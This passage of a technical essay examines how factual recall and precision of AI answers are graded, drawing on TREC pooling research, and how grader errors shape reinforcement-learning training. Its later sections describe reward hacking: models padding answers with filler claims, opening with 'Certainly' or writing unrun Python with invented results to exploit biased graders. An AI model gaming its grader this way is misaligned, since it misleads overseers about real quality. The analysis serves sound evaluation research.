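|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Single answer | Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Single answer | Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Open-ended | Vital precision | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Open-ended | Vital recall | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |

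On single-answer questions, getting the key fact wrong lowered an answer's FActScore by only 6 points but its vital precision by 24. Most of the difference comes from the number of claims in each score. Only about 4.3 of 22 claims are vital, so one false claim should lower precision by roughly 4 or 5 points across the full set and by 23 across the vital ones.

The same arithmetic explains why the method barely helps with open-ended questions. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in those answers vital, so one false claim among the 11 should lower the score by about 9 points. It fell by 7, compared with 5 for FActScore. Wanner and colleagues note that a biography has no agreed order of importance between a person's occupation, achievements and birthplace. When a judge labels this many claims vital, the label does little to single out the errors that matter.

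Both kinds of precision also miss omissions, because a missing claim can't be marked unsupported. Vital recall does catch them, falling by 25 points on single-answer questions and 11 on open-ended ones, but it depends on how the judge matches nuggets to the answer. In Wanner and colleagues' planets example, the answer with the missing fact doesn't state that there are eight planets, but it lists them all, so a reader could count them. A strict judge would mark the number as missing, while a lenient one would accept the list.

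The researchers got their clearest signal from a simpler test, which flags an answer if any vital claim in it is unsupported. It flagged 90% of the single-answer replies with a falsified key fact, but also 45% of the original replies. Some of those must have contained real errors, but others probably contained true claims that the sources didn't mention, so a flag alone is weak evidence that the main point is wrong. The matching test for omissions is useless on open-ended questions. It flagged 87% of the original answers and 91% of those with the key fact removed, because almost no answer contains all ten or so vital nuggets on its list.

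GPT-4o's labels also depended on what else was in the answer. When asked who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", it named the two songwriters, labelled those claims vital, and labelled the song's 1987 release less important. When the answer no longer named the songwriters, it raised the release date's label to okay. This is a weakness in a method meant to detect missing information, because the remaining claims can get higher labels when important ones are missing. A list of nuggets written before anyone sees the answer doesn't have this problem.

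The experiment is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4o both chose which fact to alter and decided which claims were vital. Its two judgments usually matched on single-answer questions, where there is little doubt about the main point. That doesn't show that people would have chosen the same facts in a biography, and Wanner and colleagues didn't ask any people to label importance.

### Who sets the weights?

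Counting only vital claims gives all other claims a weight of zero, which avoids having to decide how much more the vital ones matter. Wanner and colleagues would prefer to weight every claim but say it isn't clear where the weights would come from. They tried ranking the claims and reducing the weight steadily down the list. This separated good answers from bad ones less sharply, and it assumes that each claim matters more than the next, which they think is rarely true.

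Jafari and colleagues do give every fact a weight. It combines their LLM judge's ratings for relevance (r) and for salience, or how central the fact is to the topic (s), both rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1:

importance = α × r + β × s

weighted recall = total importance of the facts the answer covers / total importance of all the facts listed

The numbers α and β set the balance between relevance and salience. Suppose someone asks what Marie Curie did during the First World War, and the reference set has two facts. The judge rates the fact that she organised mobile X-ray units 5 for relevance and 3 for salience, giving r = 1 and s = 0.5. It rates her two Nobel Prizes 2 and 5, giving r = 0.25 and s = 1. An answer that mentions only one of the facts would score:

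| Weights | Mentions only the X-ray units | Mentions only the Nobel Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only (α = 1, β = 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Both equally (α = 1, β = 1) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Salience only (α = 0, β = 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, an answer that ignores the question scores almost as well as one that addresses it, and with salience alone it scores higher. Jafari and colleagues chose equal weights. They compared the three options by how much of each resulting list the models covered, and concluded that the combined score gave the most robust recall. But readers wouldn't necessarily want a list just because models do consistently well on it, and the researchers don't report asking readers which list they would prefer.

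It is also unclear what the salience rating measures. The paper defines it as how central a fact is to the main topic, but the judge's instructions define it as how important the fact is for answering the question, compared with the other facts provided. Under those instructions, Curie's Nobel Prizes should rate low on both scales. The judge would then be rating much the same thing twice, and the balance between α and β would hardly matter. The weights therefore come from the researchers who fixed α and β, whoever worded the instructions, and the LLM that supplied the ratings, all without knowledge of what the person asking wanted.

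Other researchers have drawn weights from different sources. CORE, a method for selecting claims, weights each claim by how informative it is. In *Improving the Reliability and Robustness of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Yang (2019) had crowd workers compare pairs of documents and say which was more relevant and by what ratio, partly so that researchers could base gains on people's perceptions instead of inventing them. Järvelin and Kekäläinen suggest starting from a description of the user. Steep gains such as 1, 10 and 100 suit a busy reader who wants only the best few documents, while gentle gains such as 1, 2 and 3 suit a patient one. Critics can at least dispute that description, though the choice of gains then depends on whoever describes the user.

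Finer grades also tend to lower agreement. The academics in Parry and colleagues' study matched the original assessors much less often on exact grades than on yes-or-no labels. This is partly unavoidable, since merging grades can remove disagreements but never create them. In Voorhees's pilot, two assessors also scored each answer as a whole, from 0 to 10 for content and again for organisation. Their scores put 4 of the 28 pairs of systems in different orders. When the same assessors listed nuggets and marked the vital ones, only one pair was ordered differently. The simpler decisions produced the steadier ranking, though the two tasks differed in more than the number of grades, and Voorhees mostly blames confusion about what "organisation" meant.

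Lower agreement on grades doesn't always make the final score less reliable. With a yes-or-no label, a disagreement about whether a marginal document is relevant changes its score by a full point, which is all that any relevant document is worth. With gains of 1, 2 and 3, the same disagreement changes the score by a third of what a highly relevant document is worth. With steeper gains of 1, 10 and 100, it changes the score by only a hundredth of that value, but disagreements at the top matter far more. A document that one assessor calls fairly relevant and another calls highly relevant is worth either 10 or 100. A developer who uses steep gains therefore needs assessors who agree about what is most important, and the labels for Prince Edward's wedding suggest that they often won't.

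Collecting votes partly avoids this problem, because each person makes only a quick yes-or-no decision and the grades come from the count. Dang and Lin considered asking each assessor for a finer rating too, but decided that the benefit wouldn't justify the extra time. Voting has the best evidence behind it of the methods tried so far, but it measures how many people consider a fact vital, not how much the fact matters to those people. If one assessor in ten takes lithium, the warning about ibuprofen might get a single vote and be weighted about the same as AARP's spending on research.

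## What happens to relevant facts that nobody listed?

People can vote on how much the lithium warning matters only if it is on the list. If nobody put it there, an answer that includes the warning gets no more credit for recall than one that leaves it out. Search researchers have the same problem with relevant documents that no assessor has read. They found that these gaps barely affect the ranking of search engines when the pool of documents to assess is large and varied, but can matter a lot when the pool is small or comes from engines that all search alike. The lists of facts used to grade AI answers come from far fewer sources, in one case four models.

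### How pooling works

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, describe how NIST built the TREC-8 collection in 1999. It had 50 questions and about 525,000 documents, so judging every document for every question would have taken some 26 million decisions. NIST used a pool instead:

1. **Collect results.** Research teams submitted 129 "runs", each containing one system's ranked list of documents for every question.
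2. **Merge the top results.** For each question, NIST took the first 100 documents from 71 of the runs and removed duplicates.
3. **Judge the pool.** Assessors marked each remaining document relevant or not relevant, which took 86,830 judgments.
4. **Reject the rest.** Every document outside the pool counted as not relevant.

The assessors read about 0.3% of the collection for each question. Counting the unread documents as irrelevant assumes that the pool, drawn from enough good and varied systems, contains nearly everything relevant. When that assumption is wrong, a later search engine loses precision for returning a relevant document from outside the pool.

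*How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) tested the assumption on earlier TREC collections. *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections* (Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2010) reports that Zobel found pooling could miss up to half of the relevant documents without seriously changing the order of the systems. Part of the reason, according to NIST's summary, is that the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across questions, so most systems lost about as much as their rivals.

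Zobel's test estimates how a run would have scored if it had not contributed to the pool. The researcher deletes the relevant documents that only this run found, then scores it again. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that scores changed by an average of 0.5% on TREC-5 and 2.2% on TREC-3, no more than they might from a change of assessor. In a stricter version, which deletes every relevant document that only one team found, the average change was 0.8% on TREC-8 but 6.3% on that year's collection for searching across languages. However, if all the runs miss the same relevant documents, deleting one run's discoveries changes little, and the pool looks complete even though it isn't.

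### When the pool is too small for the collection

Buckley and colleagues were able to detect a flawed pool because it happened to include one unusual run. In 2005, NIST reused 50 old questions on AQUAINT, a new collection of about a million news articles, and pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. Most of the runs relied heavily on the words in each question's title. The unusual run, from the company Sabir Research, instead used queries built from 250 terms that were common in documents already judged relevant to the same questions in an older collection.

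Sabir's run was only slightly better than the median, but 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant and had not been contributed by any other team. Its average precision, which rewards ranking relevant documents high, was 0.266, but would have been 0.202 without those 405 documents. If Sabir had built the same system a year later, researchers would have seen the lower score and had no reason to doubt it.

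This happened because documents containing the title words crowded out others. Search engines rank such documents first, and a larger collection has more of them. On AQUAINT they filled most of the 55 places, leaving little room for relevant articles that used other words. Buckley and colleagues measured how often title words appeared in the known relevant documents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure was 0.719 for AQUAINT and 0.588 for the older, smaller collection, and it was higher on AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 questions. For the documents that only Sabir had found, it was 0.530. The collections also differed in their assessors and in the kinds of documents they held, but the low figure for the Sabir documents is hard to explain without crowding.

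Larger collections probably have the same bias, but there is less evidence of it. NIST's 2005 web collection had 25 million pages, and its title-word figure was 0.898. Zobel's test found an average change of only 3.9%, which looked acceptable, but nearly all the runs had started from the title words and so were likely to miss the same pages. Buckley and colleagues call their evidence of bias circumstantial, because no run revealed it directly, the way Sabir's had on AQUAINT.

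They also point out that the error is mostly conservative. An unjudged document can lower a new system's score but not raise it, so a new method that beats the pooled systems has really beaten them. But researchers may abandon a good method because its improvement doesn't show in the scores.

### Leaving unjudged documents out of the score

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref (short for "binary preference"), which uses only judged documents. It checks how often a system ranks a document known to be irrelevant above one known to be relevant. If assessors have found R relevant documents for a question,

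bpref = (1 / R) × sum of (1 − n / R)

The sum runs over the relevant documents that the system returned. For each one, n is the number of documents ranked above it that were judged irrelevant, up to a maximum of R.

Suppose assessors know of two relevant documents, and a search engine returns five results in this order: unjudged, relevant, irrelevant, unjudged, relevant. No document judged irrelevant ranks above the first relevant one, so it scores 1. One ranks above the second, so it scores 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. Bpref is the average of these scores, 0.75, and the unjudged documents don't affect it.

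That figure could be far from the true value. If an assessor read the two unjudged documents, bpref would fall to 0.25 if both were irrelevant and rise to 0.875 if both were relevant.

Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by deleting judgments at random, until as few as 1% were left, and found it more robust than the usual measures. Random deletion leaves a fair sample, but the documents that pooling misses tend to be of a particular kind. Bpref can't give credit for a relevant document that nobody has judged. On NIST's large web collections, it ranked the systems almost exactly as the standard measure did, so it showed no sign of the bias that Buckley and colleagues later suspected.

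### Are old collections fair to neural search engines?

Neural search engines can match a question to a document that shares few words with it, so they seemed likely to score too low when graded with old pools. In 2022, Voorhees and colleagues tested this on TREC-8. They ran three neural systems and two keyword systems on the old questions, and added 52 runs from 1999 that NIST hadn't pooled. Assessors then judged every unjudged document that any of these runs had ranked in its top 50.

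Only 158 of the 3,842 new documents were relevant, and the assessors found no relevant ones for 18 of the 50 questions. No run gained more than 23 relevant documents across the 50 questions. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings of all 134 runs was 0.993 by average precision and 0.999 by the share of relevant documents in the top ten.

TREC-8's pools were unusually good because people had helped to make them. Thirteen of the 129 runs were "manual", meaning that a person had worked to improve the results, from adjusting a query to reading documents and searching again. Only manual runs had found 1,131 of the 4,728 known relevant documents. When Voorhees and colleagues removed these documents and added results from the new systems and the unpooled automatic runs, they recovered fewer than 100 of them. The ranking still hardly changed, with a tau of 0.982, because the manual runs were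 good enough to stay ahead without the documents only they had found, and the automatic runs had never returned those documents in their top 100.

The study doesn't guarantee that every new system will be scored fairly. Two of the three neural systems scored below the plain keyword search, because the researchers had trained them on other data and did not adapt them to news articles. A stronger system might find more relevant documents that nobody listed. Voorhees and colleagues think such a system is unlikely to be badly misjudged, since it would have to find many of these documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on many questions.

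They also limit the result to deep pools like TREC-8's. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, studied pools only ten documents deep and warned that collections built from older systems alone might be unfair to neural ones. Parry and colleagues also note that NIST discourages using its 2021 Deep Learning collection because the number of documents had grown so much that pooling bias was a concern.

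### Reference facts from four models

*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brought something close to pooling into factuality grading. Its benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 questions, each with a set of reference facts. For 649 questions that people had put to chatbots, the researchers collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. They split the answers into claims, checked each against Google results, and kept all the supported ones. The other 447 questions came from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, and their reference facts came from human answers with more than 35 upvotes.

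TREC's assessors judged whether each pooled document was relevant, but the claims pooled for the 649 chatbot questions were judged on whether they were true. The resulting list can therefore omit an important fact that none of the four models gave, or include filler that is true and that one of them gave.

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen every day. The four models' answers yield ten supported claims. Nine are about risks and doses, and the tenth is that ibuprofen first went on sale in Britain in 1969. Two newer models then answer with seven true claims each. Both include the same six of the nine useful facts. Model A adds the 1969 date, while model B adds that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, which none of the four had mentioned. A better list would replace the date with the lithium warning.

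| | Precision | Recall, four-model list | Recall, better list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (adds the date) | 1.00 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Model B (adds the warning) | 1.00 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

Model B gave the better answer but got the lower score. It would have scored higher if it had been one of the models used to make the list. The error is slightly less serious than in search, where an unlisted document also lowers precision. Here a grader checks the lithium claim separately and counts it as supported, so the claim doesn't raise recall, but it doesn't lower precision either.

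Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may be incomplete and say this would make recall too low. That is true for an answer that includes a fact missing from the list. If the answer also leaves the fact out, recall comes out too high because the omission isn't counted. Zobel's work pointed to overestimated recall for the same reason.

They also mark the scores of the four contributing models as possibly inflated. Comparing the two halves of the benchmark suggests that the inflation is real:

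| Model | Contributed facts? | Recall, model-written lists (rank of 12) | Recall, Reddit lists (rank of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 77.1% (1st) | 16.5% (5th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | 70.7% (2nd) | 17.5% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 69.4% (3rd) | 15.9% (7th) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 68.4% (4th) | 13.8% (9th) |
| Mistral 123B | No | 67.3% (5th) | 16.6% (4th) |
| Mistral 24B | No | 61.5% (8th) | 17.5% (2nd) |

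The contributors took the top four places on the lists they had helped to write. Their average recall there was about 12 points higher than the other eight models', but on the Reddit lists the gap was less than one point. Some of the 12 points must reflect ability, since the contributors include the largest models in the test. The two halves also contain different questions, and the Reddit scores are so close together that small differences change the ranks. The table can't separate these causes, but Zobel's test could. Researchers would delete the facts that only GPT-4o had supplied, rescore that model, and do the same for the other three.

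The four models date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. A 2026 model's answers probably contain more true and useful facts that are missing from these lists, so the benchmark likely understates the newer model's lead over the older ones.

### When the reference is only a number

F1@K avoids the problem of unlisted facts because it has no list. The lithium warning counts as one supported claim, as does the 1969 date. But someone still has to choose the group of models whose median number of claims becomes K. This group works like a pool, except that it supplies a number of claims instead of a list of facts.

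Jafari and colleagues object that we can't tell from models' behaviour how many facts a good answer needs, because that depends on the question and on how much detail the person wants. Using a single K, or required number of facts, for a whole set of questions makes this worse, because it can overestimate coverage on simple questions and underestimate it on complex ones, as Liu and colleagues point out.

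K also changes with the choice of models. Amatya and colleagues took one set of biographies and scored it with five values of K, each from a different group of models that they had evaluated during their study. The answers and the labels on their claims stayed the same:

| Models that set K | K | F1@K, untrained model | F1@K, model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, including five variants that give very short answers | 5 | .442 | .464 |
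| Ten | 14 | .398 | .430 |
| Nine | 20 | .371 | .399 |
| Six | 23 | .357 | .382 |
| One | 29 | .331 | .347 |

Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's score by .111, while the two models in the table never differed by more than .032. Anyone who compares F1@K scores from two papers that use different values of K could easily mistake the effect of K for a better model.

The lowest K shows how odd this measure of recall can be. One training method produced a model that usually answered in a few words, averaging 0.6 claims per biography. Five variants of that model were enough to lower the median to 5. With K at 5, an answer with five supported claims gets the same perfect recall as one with 30.

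In this experiment, the six models ranked in the same order on biographies at every K. This resembles Zobel's finding, and for a similar reason, since changing K moves most of the scores in the same direction, though by different amounts. The model with very short answers lost four fifths of its score, falling from .164 to .034, while the untrained model lost a quarter.

Small differences between models were less robust. After filtering out irrelevant claims, Amatya and colleagues found only two statistically significant improvements over the untrained model. One was higher precision for the model with very short answers, which they dismiss as an artefact of saying almost nothing. The other was on biographies, where a model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward scored an F1@20 of .342, against .325 for the untrained model. When the researchers added this model to the group whose median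 sets K, K rose from 20 to 23 and the improvement was no longer significant.

They kept K at 20 so that one new run would not change every other model's score. Fixing K in advance is sensible and makes the scores within their study comparable, but they describe 20 as one of several reasonable choices. An improvement that is significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23 is therefore weak evidence that the training worked.

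### What each remedy leaves out

Adding models from other developers, or models with web search, to the pool would catch some of the facts that the original four omitted, but models trained on similar web pages may omit the same facts. On TREC-8, the new runs together recovered fewer than a tenth of the relevant documents that only manual runs had found, which suggests that people find relevant documents that additional software misses. Even a varied pool can produce a biased collection, as AQUAINT's did, although its 50 runs included many with human involvement. The variety did allow researchers to notice the bias.

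**Human-written references.** No tested model wrote FactRBench's Reddit lists, so none has the advantage of having supplied the facts. But the lists contain only what a few volunteers chose to mention, and experts often skip what seems obvious to them. Readers may also upvote an entertaining digression as much as a necessary fact. All 12 models had a recall below 18% on these lists. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of human answers, but it is unclear how many of the missing facts a reader would have wanted.

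Jafari and colleagues build their lists of relevant facts from retrieved documents instead of model answers, so the lists don't favour any model's answers. But the lists omit any fact missing from those documents. Amatya and colleagues found that a person's Wikipedia article supported only about two fifths of the biography claims that web search supported. A wider search finds more, but the search engine may favour documents that repeat the question's words. A page about lithium that lists ibuprofen among the drugs to avoid could easily rank too low to be included.

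**Judging new facts as they appear.** When a new model makes a supported claim that is not on the list, an assessor could decide whether to add it. This is the most direct remedy, and it would have allowed the lithium warning to count. It also takes the most work, because every new model brings more claims to judge, and researchers must score all the earlier answers again whenever the list changes. They also have to check new claims from many models, because if developers submit only their own model's claims, the list will gradually come to favour that model. Voorhees and colleagues guarded against this by judging new documents from 52 old runs alongside those from the five new ones.

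Even this remedy can't add a fact that no model has stated. Search researchers can look for what their pool missed by sampling documents outside it. Soboroff (2007) describes how NIST did this for a large web collection in 2006, judging a shallow pool first and then a random sample of further documents. The systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool. Factuality researchers can't do the same, because nobody has a complete collection of the facts relevant to a question.

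Evaluators can at least report how well a list of facts covers the relevant claims made by the model they are testing. Carterette and colleagues proposed a simple warning sign for search engines, which is the share of a new system's results that assessors have already judged. The equivalent for factual recall would be the share of a model's supported and relevant claims that match something on the list. If that share is much lower for a new model than for the models that supplied the facts, the new model's recall score is probably too low.

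## How do wrong relevance judgments change what a model is rewarded for?

Training changes the model to raise the grader's score, so a grader's mistake about relevance can become part of the model's behaviour. Researchers can add a caveat to a benchmark score they know is too low, but training uses the score as given. Random mistakes mostly make training slower, while mistakes that consistently favour or penalise one kind of claim can change what the model writes, even if they affect only a few labels.

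### How training compares answers

Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break into four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model writes several answers to the same question. Rad and colleagues used eight per question, and Chen and colleagues used four.
2. **Score.** A grader gives each answer a reward.
3. **Compare.** The procedure subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. It usually then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's advantage.
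4. **Update.** The procedure adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Chen and colleagues leave out the division, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose factual precision is the whole reward, and three of four sampled answers match the earlier example, with five of ten claims supported. Each scores 0.50. The fourth adds ten true filler claims, so 15 of its 20 claims are supported and it scores 0.75. The group mean is about 0.56, which gives the padded answer an advantage of +0.19 and the others −0.06 each. Training then makes the whole padded answer more likely, including its five unsupported claims.

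A model's answers vary in how many asides they contain. If answers with more asides tend to score above the mean, training makes asides more common, even if the model isn't padding deliberately.

Subtracting the mean also removes any error that affects every answer in the group equally, so a judge's generosity has no effect on training if it raises all four scores by the same amount. *RuACT* (2026) makes a similar point about grading by checklist, where a criterion that all or none of the sampled answers meet cancels out of the advantage. A mistake about relevance therefore changes what the model learns only if it raises or lowers the scores of some answers to a question more than others.

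### When does filler pay?

Suppose an answer has S supported claims out of T, so its precision is P = S/T. The model adds n more claims, each with probability q of being supported. Expected precision becomes

(S + nq) / (T + n)

and the change from before is

n(q − P) / (T + n)

This is positive whenever q is greater than P, so adding claims raises precision if they are more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer. The formula does not depend on what the claims are about. In the example, n is 10, q is 1 and P is 0.50, so precision rises by 10 × 0.50 / 20, or 0.25.

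Strictly, q is the chance that the grader finds support for a claim, which is only roughly the chance that the claim is true. This gives the model even more incentive to write filler. The grader will find many web pages to support the claim that garden designers consider the soil, but may find none to support a true claim about where a little-known designer went to school.

The incentive to add filler is strongest on subjects the model knows least about. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, the untrained model's precision averaged about 0.35 on biographies and 0.62 on a broader set of fact-seeking instructions, with 28 to 29 claims per answer. Adding ten filler claims, each with a 90% chance of support, to an average answer would raise its precision by about 0.14 on a biography but only 0.07 on the broader set. Adding a relevant claim that the model is only 30% sure of would lower the biography's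 expected precision. A model rewarded this way is likely to drop uncertain facts about the person and add safe facts about something else.

Chen and colleagues used a slightly different term for precision, S/(T + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. The extra 1 avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also discourages one-sentence answers, because one supported claim scores 1/2 while ten score 10/11. But adding a claim now raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is above S/(T + 1), a lower threshold than S/T. If five of ten claims are supported, the threshold is about 0.45 instead of 0.5. Amatya and colleagues point out that this term therefore rewards extra claims even when precision stays the same.

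### A filter that catches most filler

A relevance filter weakens the incentive. Suppose it keeps each relevant claim with probability a and each filler claim with probability b, and that precision counts only the claims it keeps. After the model adds n true filler claims, precision is approximately

(aS + bn) / (aT + bn)

A perfect filter has a = 1 and b = 0, and the filler has no effect. The audit of Amatya and colleagues' filter, which confirmed 99% of its "relevant" labels and 55% of its "irrelevant" ones, gives some idea of what a real filter does. But those percentages aren't a and b, which also depend on how often the filter removes claims. On biographies, it reduced the untrained model's supported claims from 12.0 to 10.6 per answer, or by about 12%. For every 100 supported claims, that implies:

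| | Relevant | Filler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 87.1 | 0.9 | 88 |
| Removed | 5.4 | 6.6 | 12 |
| Total | 92.5 | 7.5 | 100 |

So a is 87.1/92.5, or about 0.94, and b is 0.9/7.5, or about 0.12. With these values, the ten filler claims raise the example's precision from 0.50 to

(0.94 × 5 + 0.12 × 10) / (0.94 × 10 + 0.12 × 10) = 5.9 / 10.6 = 0.56

Padding still raises the score, though to well below the 0.75 it reached without the filter. Since only the ratio of b to a matters, each filler claim now counts for about an eighth of a relevant one, and the model would need nearly 80 filler claims to reach 0.75. But as long as b is above zero, filler still raises the score whenever q is greater than P, so the filter hasn't changed the direction of the incentive.

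This calculation is only illustrative. b depends heavily on the 99% figure, which rests on only two wrongly kept claims. If the true figure were 97%, b would be about 0.29 and the padded answer would score 0.62. The calculation also applies percentages from a balanced sample to ordinary supported claims and assumes that the filter treats supported and unsupported relevant claims alike.

The result also depends on whether removed claims stay in the total, as they seem to in Amatya and colleagues' scores. If they do, padding lowers the score from 4.7/10, or 0.47, to 5.9/20, or 0.30. But each relevant claim that the filter removes by mistake then counts against the model.

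Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel much of the filter's benefit when removed claims no longer count toward the total. If three answers score 0.50 and a padded one scores 0.75, the padded answer's advantage after the division is about +1.7. If the filter reduces the 0.75 to 0.56, it removes about three quarters of the gain from padding, but the advantage is still about +1.7 because the spread shrinks by the same proportion. Real answers also differ in other ways, so the smaller gain would matter less beside those differences, but the incentive to pad may still fall by less than three quarters.

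### The same error rate can teach opposite lessons

Averaging over many questions helped keep Voorhees's rankings stable when the assessors changed. GRPO compares answers to one question at a time, where relevance judgments are least dependable, so training on them may be less reliable.

Training averages over many comparisons. Each one changes the model only slightly, and Chen and colleagues trained on about 4,000 questions. The effects of a judge's mistakes largely cancel if it wrongly removes different kinds of useful claims from different answers, but they add up if it always removes the same kind.

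*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if it depends only on whether the answer really deserves the reward, and systematic if it also depends on something about the question or the answer, such as a word the answer contains. The model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

Suppose an answer about ibuprofen makes four relevant claims, three of them supported, and the model can add the lithium warning as a fifth. Suppose also that warnings make up 6% of the relevant claims across a set of answers. Two filters each remove 6% of the relevant claims by mistake but still count them in the total. One removes claims at random, and the other removes every warning and nothing else.

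| Filter | Expected precision with the warning | Expected precision without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Removes 6% of relevant claims at random | 0.752 | 0.705 |
| Removes every warning | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Under the random filter, the answer with the warning still scores higher on average, so the model learns to include it, while under the other filter it learns to leave the warning out. An audit that reported only the overall error rate would not distinguish the two filters. If removed claims did not count toward the total, the last row would show 0.75 in both columns, and the model would have no reason to include or omit the warning.

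Human raters can make systematic errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters under the same conditions may be biased in the same direction on certain kinds of prompt. A reward model, which is trained to predict raters' preferences, is then likely to learn that bias. The paper cites evidence that more data doesn't reliably prevent this kind of bias from growing.

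### What happens when researchers corrupt the reward

Rad and colleagues tested random errors by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. Unit tests showed whether each program was correct, and the researchers then reversed some of those verdicts at random. Their theory predicts that one number settles the direction of learning:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

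When J is positive, the model should improve at a speed that depends on J. A J of 0.5, for instance, should require roughly twice as much training as a perfect grader. At zero the model should learn nothing, and below zero it should get worse. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems at the first attempt. The averages after training, over five runs each, were:

| Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | J | Problems solved |
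|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results match the predicted direction. They don't show whether the models with noisy rewards would eventually have caught up, because every run stopped after two passes through the data.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, accepting wrong answers appears to do more harm than rejecting correct ones. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports the same asymmetry in models that learn from rewards they generate themselves. This would favour a strict relevance filter, since keeping filler is equivalent to accepting a wrong answer.

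For the filter in the previous example, the equivalent of J is a − b, or 0.82. Rad and colleagues' theory doesn't carry over directly, because each program in their experiment is either right or wrong, and training moves the model from wrong ones to right ones. An answer made of many claims can contain both relevant facts and filler, so the model can keep its relevant facts and add filler as well. A high J only guarantees that relevant claims earn more reward than filler does.

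Other experiments with random errors had mixed results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders, most of them in mathematics. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with unaltered rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. Chen and colleagues and Amatya and colleagues each trained a version of that Llama model, so the Qwen result may be a poor guide to factuality training.

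The effect of an error also depends on whether it covers a whole group of answers or a single one. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups left the best result within 2 points of clean training, while reversing them for just 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3 to 5 points. This supports the worry about comparisons within a question, and suggests that a judge who misreads the question may do less damage than one who labels similar answers inconsistently.

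Random errors can also lower the final result if training has a fixed budget or penalizes moving too far from the original model. In one study with both conditions, the result fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. It is therefore too optimistic to assume in practice that noise only slows learning, although that is a fair summary of the theory.

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic grading errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They altered a perfect grader so that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and its true success rate stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under the unaltered grader. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python code that was never run, followed by an invented result, and its true success rate fell to 0.6%.

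The paper attributes the difference to how often the model produced the rewarded pattern before training and whether answers with the pattern tended to be better or worse than average. Rewarding a common pattern caused a collapse if the pattern accompanied worse answers and a plateau if it accompanied better ones. Rare patterns that accompanied worse answers usually faded.

Rewarding filler would probably cause a plateau, with the score rising while the useful part of the answer stopped improving. Filler is already common in long answers and can appear alongside correct, relevant facts without making them wrong. A plateau would be harder to notice than a collapse. This prediction extrapolates from arithmetic with a yes-or-no reward. The result could be worse where filler replaces the answer, as when a model describes immigration law instead of Leon Wildes.

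A low initial rate of grading errors did little to protect training. In another test by Egashira and colleagues, the grader accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number, and training reached a plateau. They then halved the range by allowing answers to be off in only one direction, so the grader made fewer errors at first. The results got worse, probably because the errors now steadily pushed the model towards guessing too high or too low.

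The plateaus mostly disappeared when the researchers used the correct grader once every ten steps, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every other step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Occasional checks by a careful human assessor might likewise preserve the useful part of an answer without removing the padding around it.

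Models don't learn to exploit every bias in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that adds known biases to an LLM judge and measures whether a model learns to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that models exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never found the other two.

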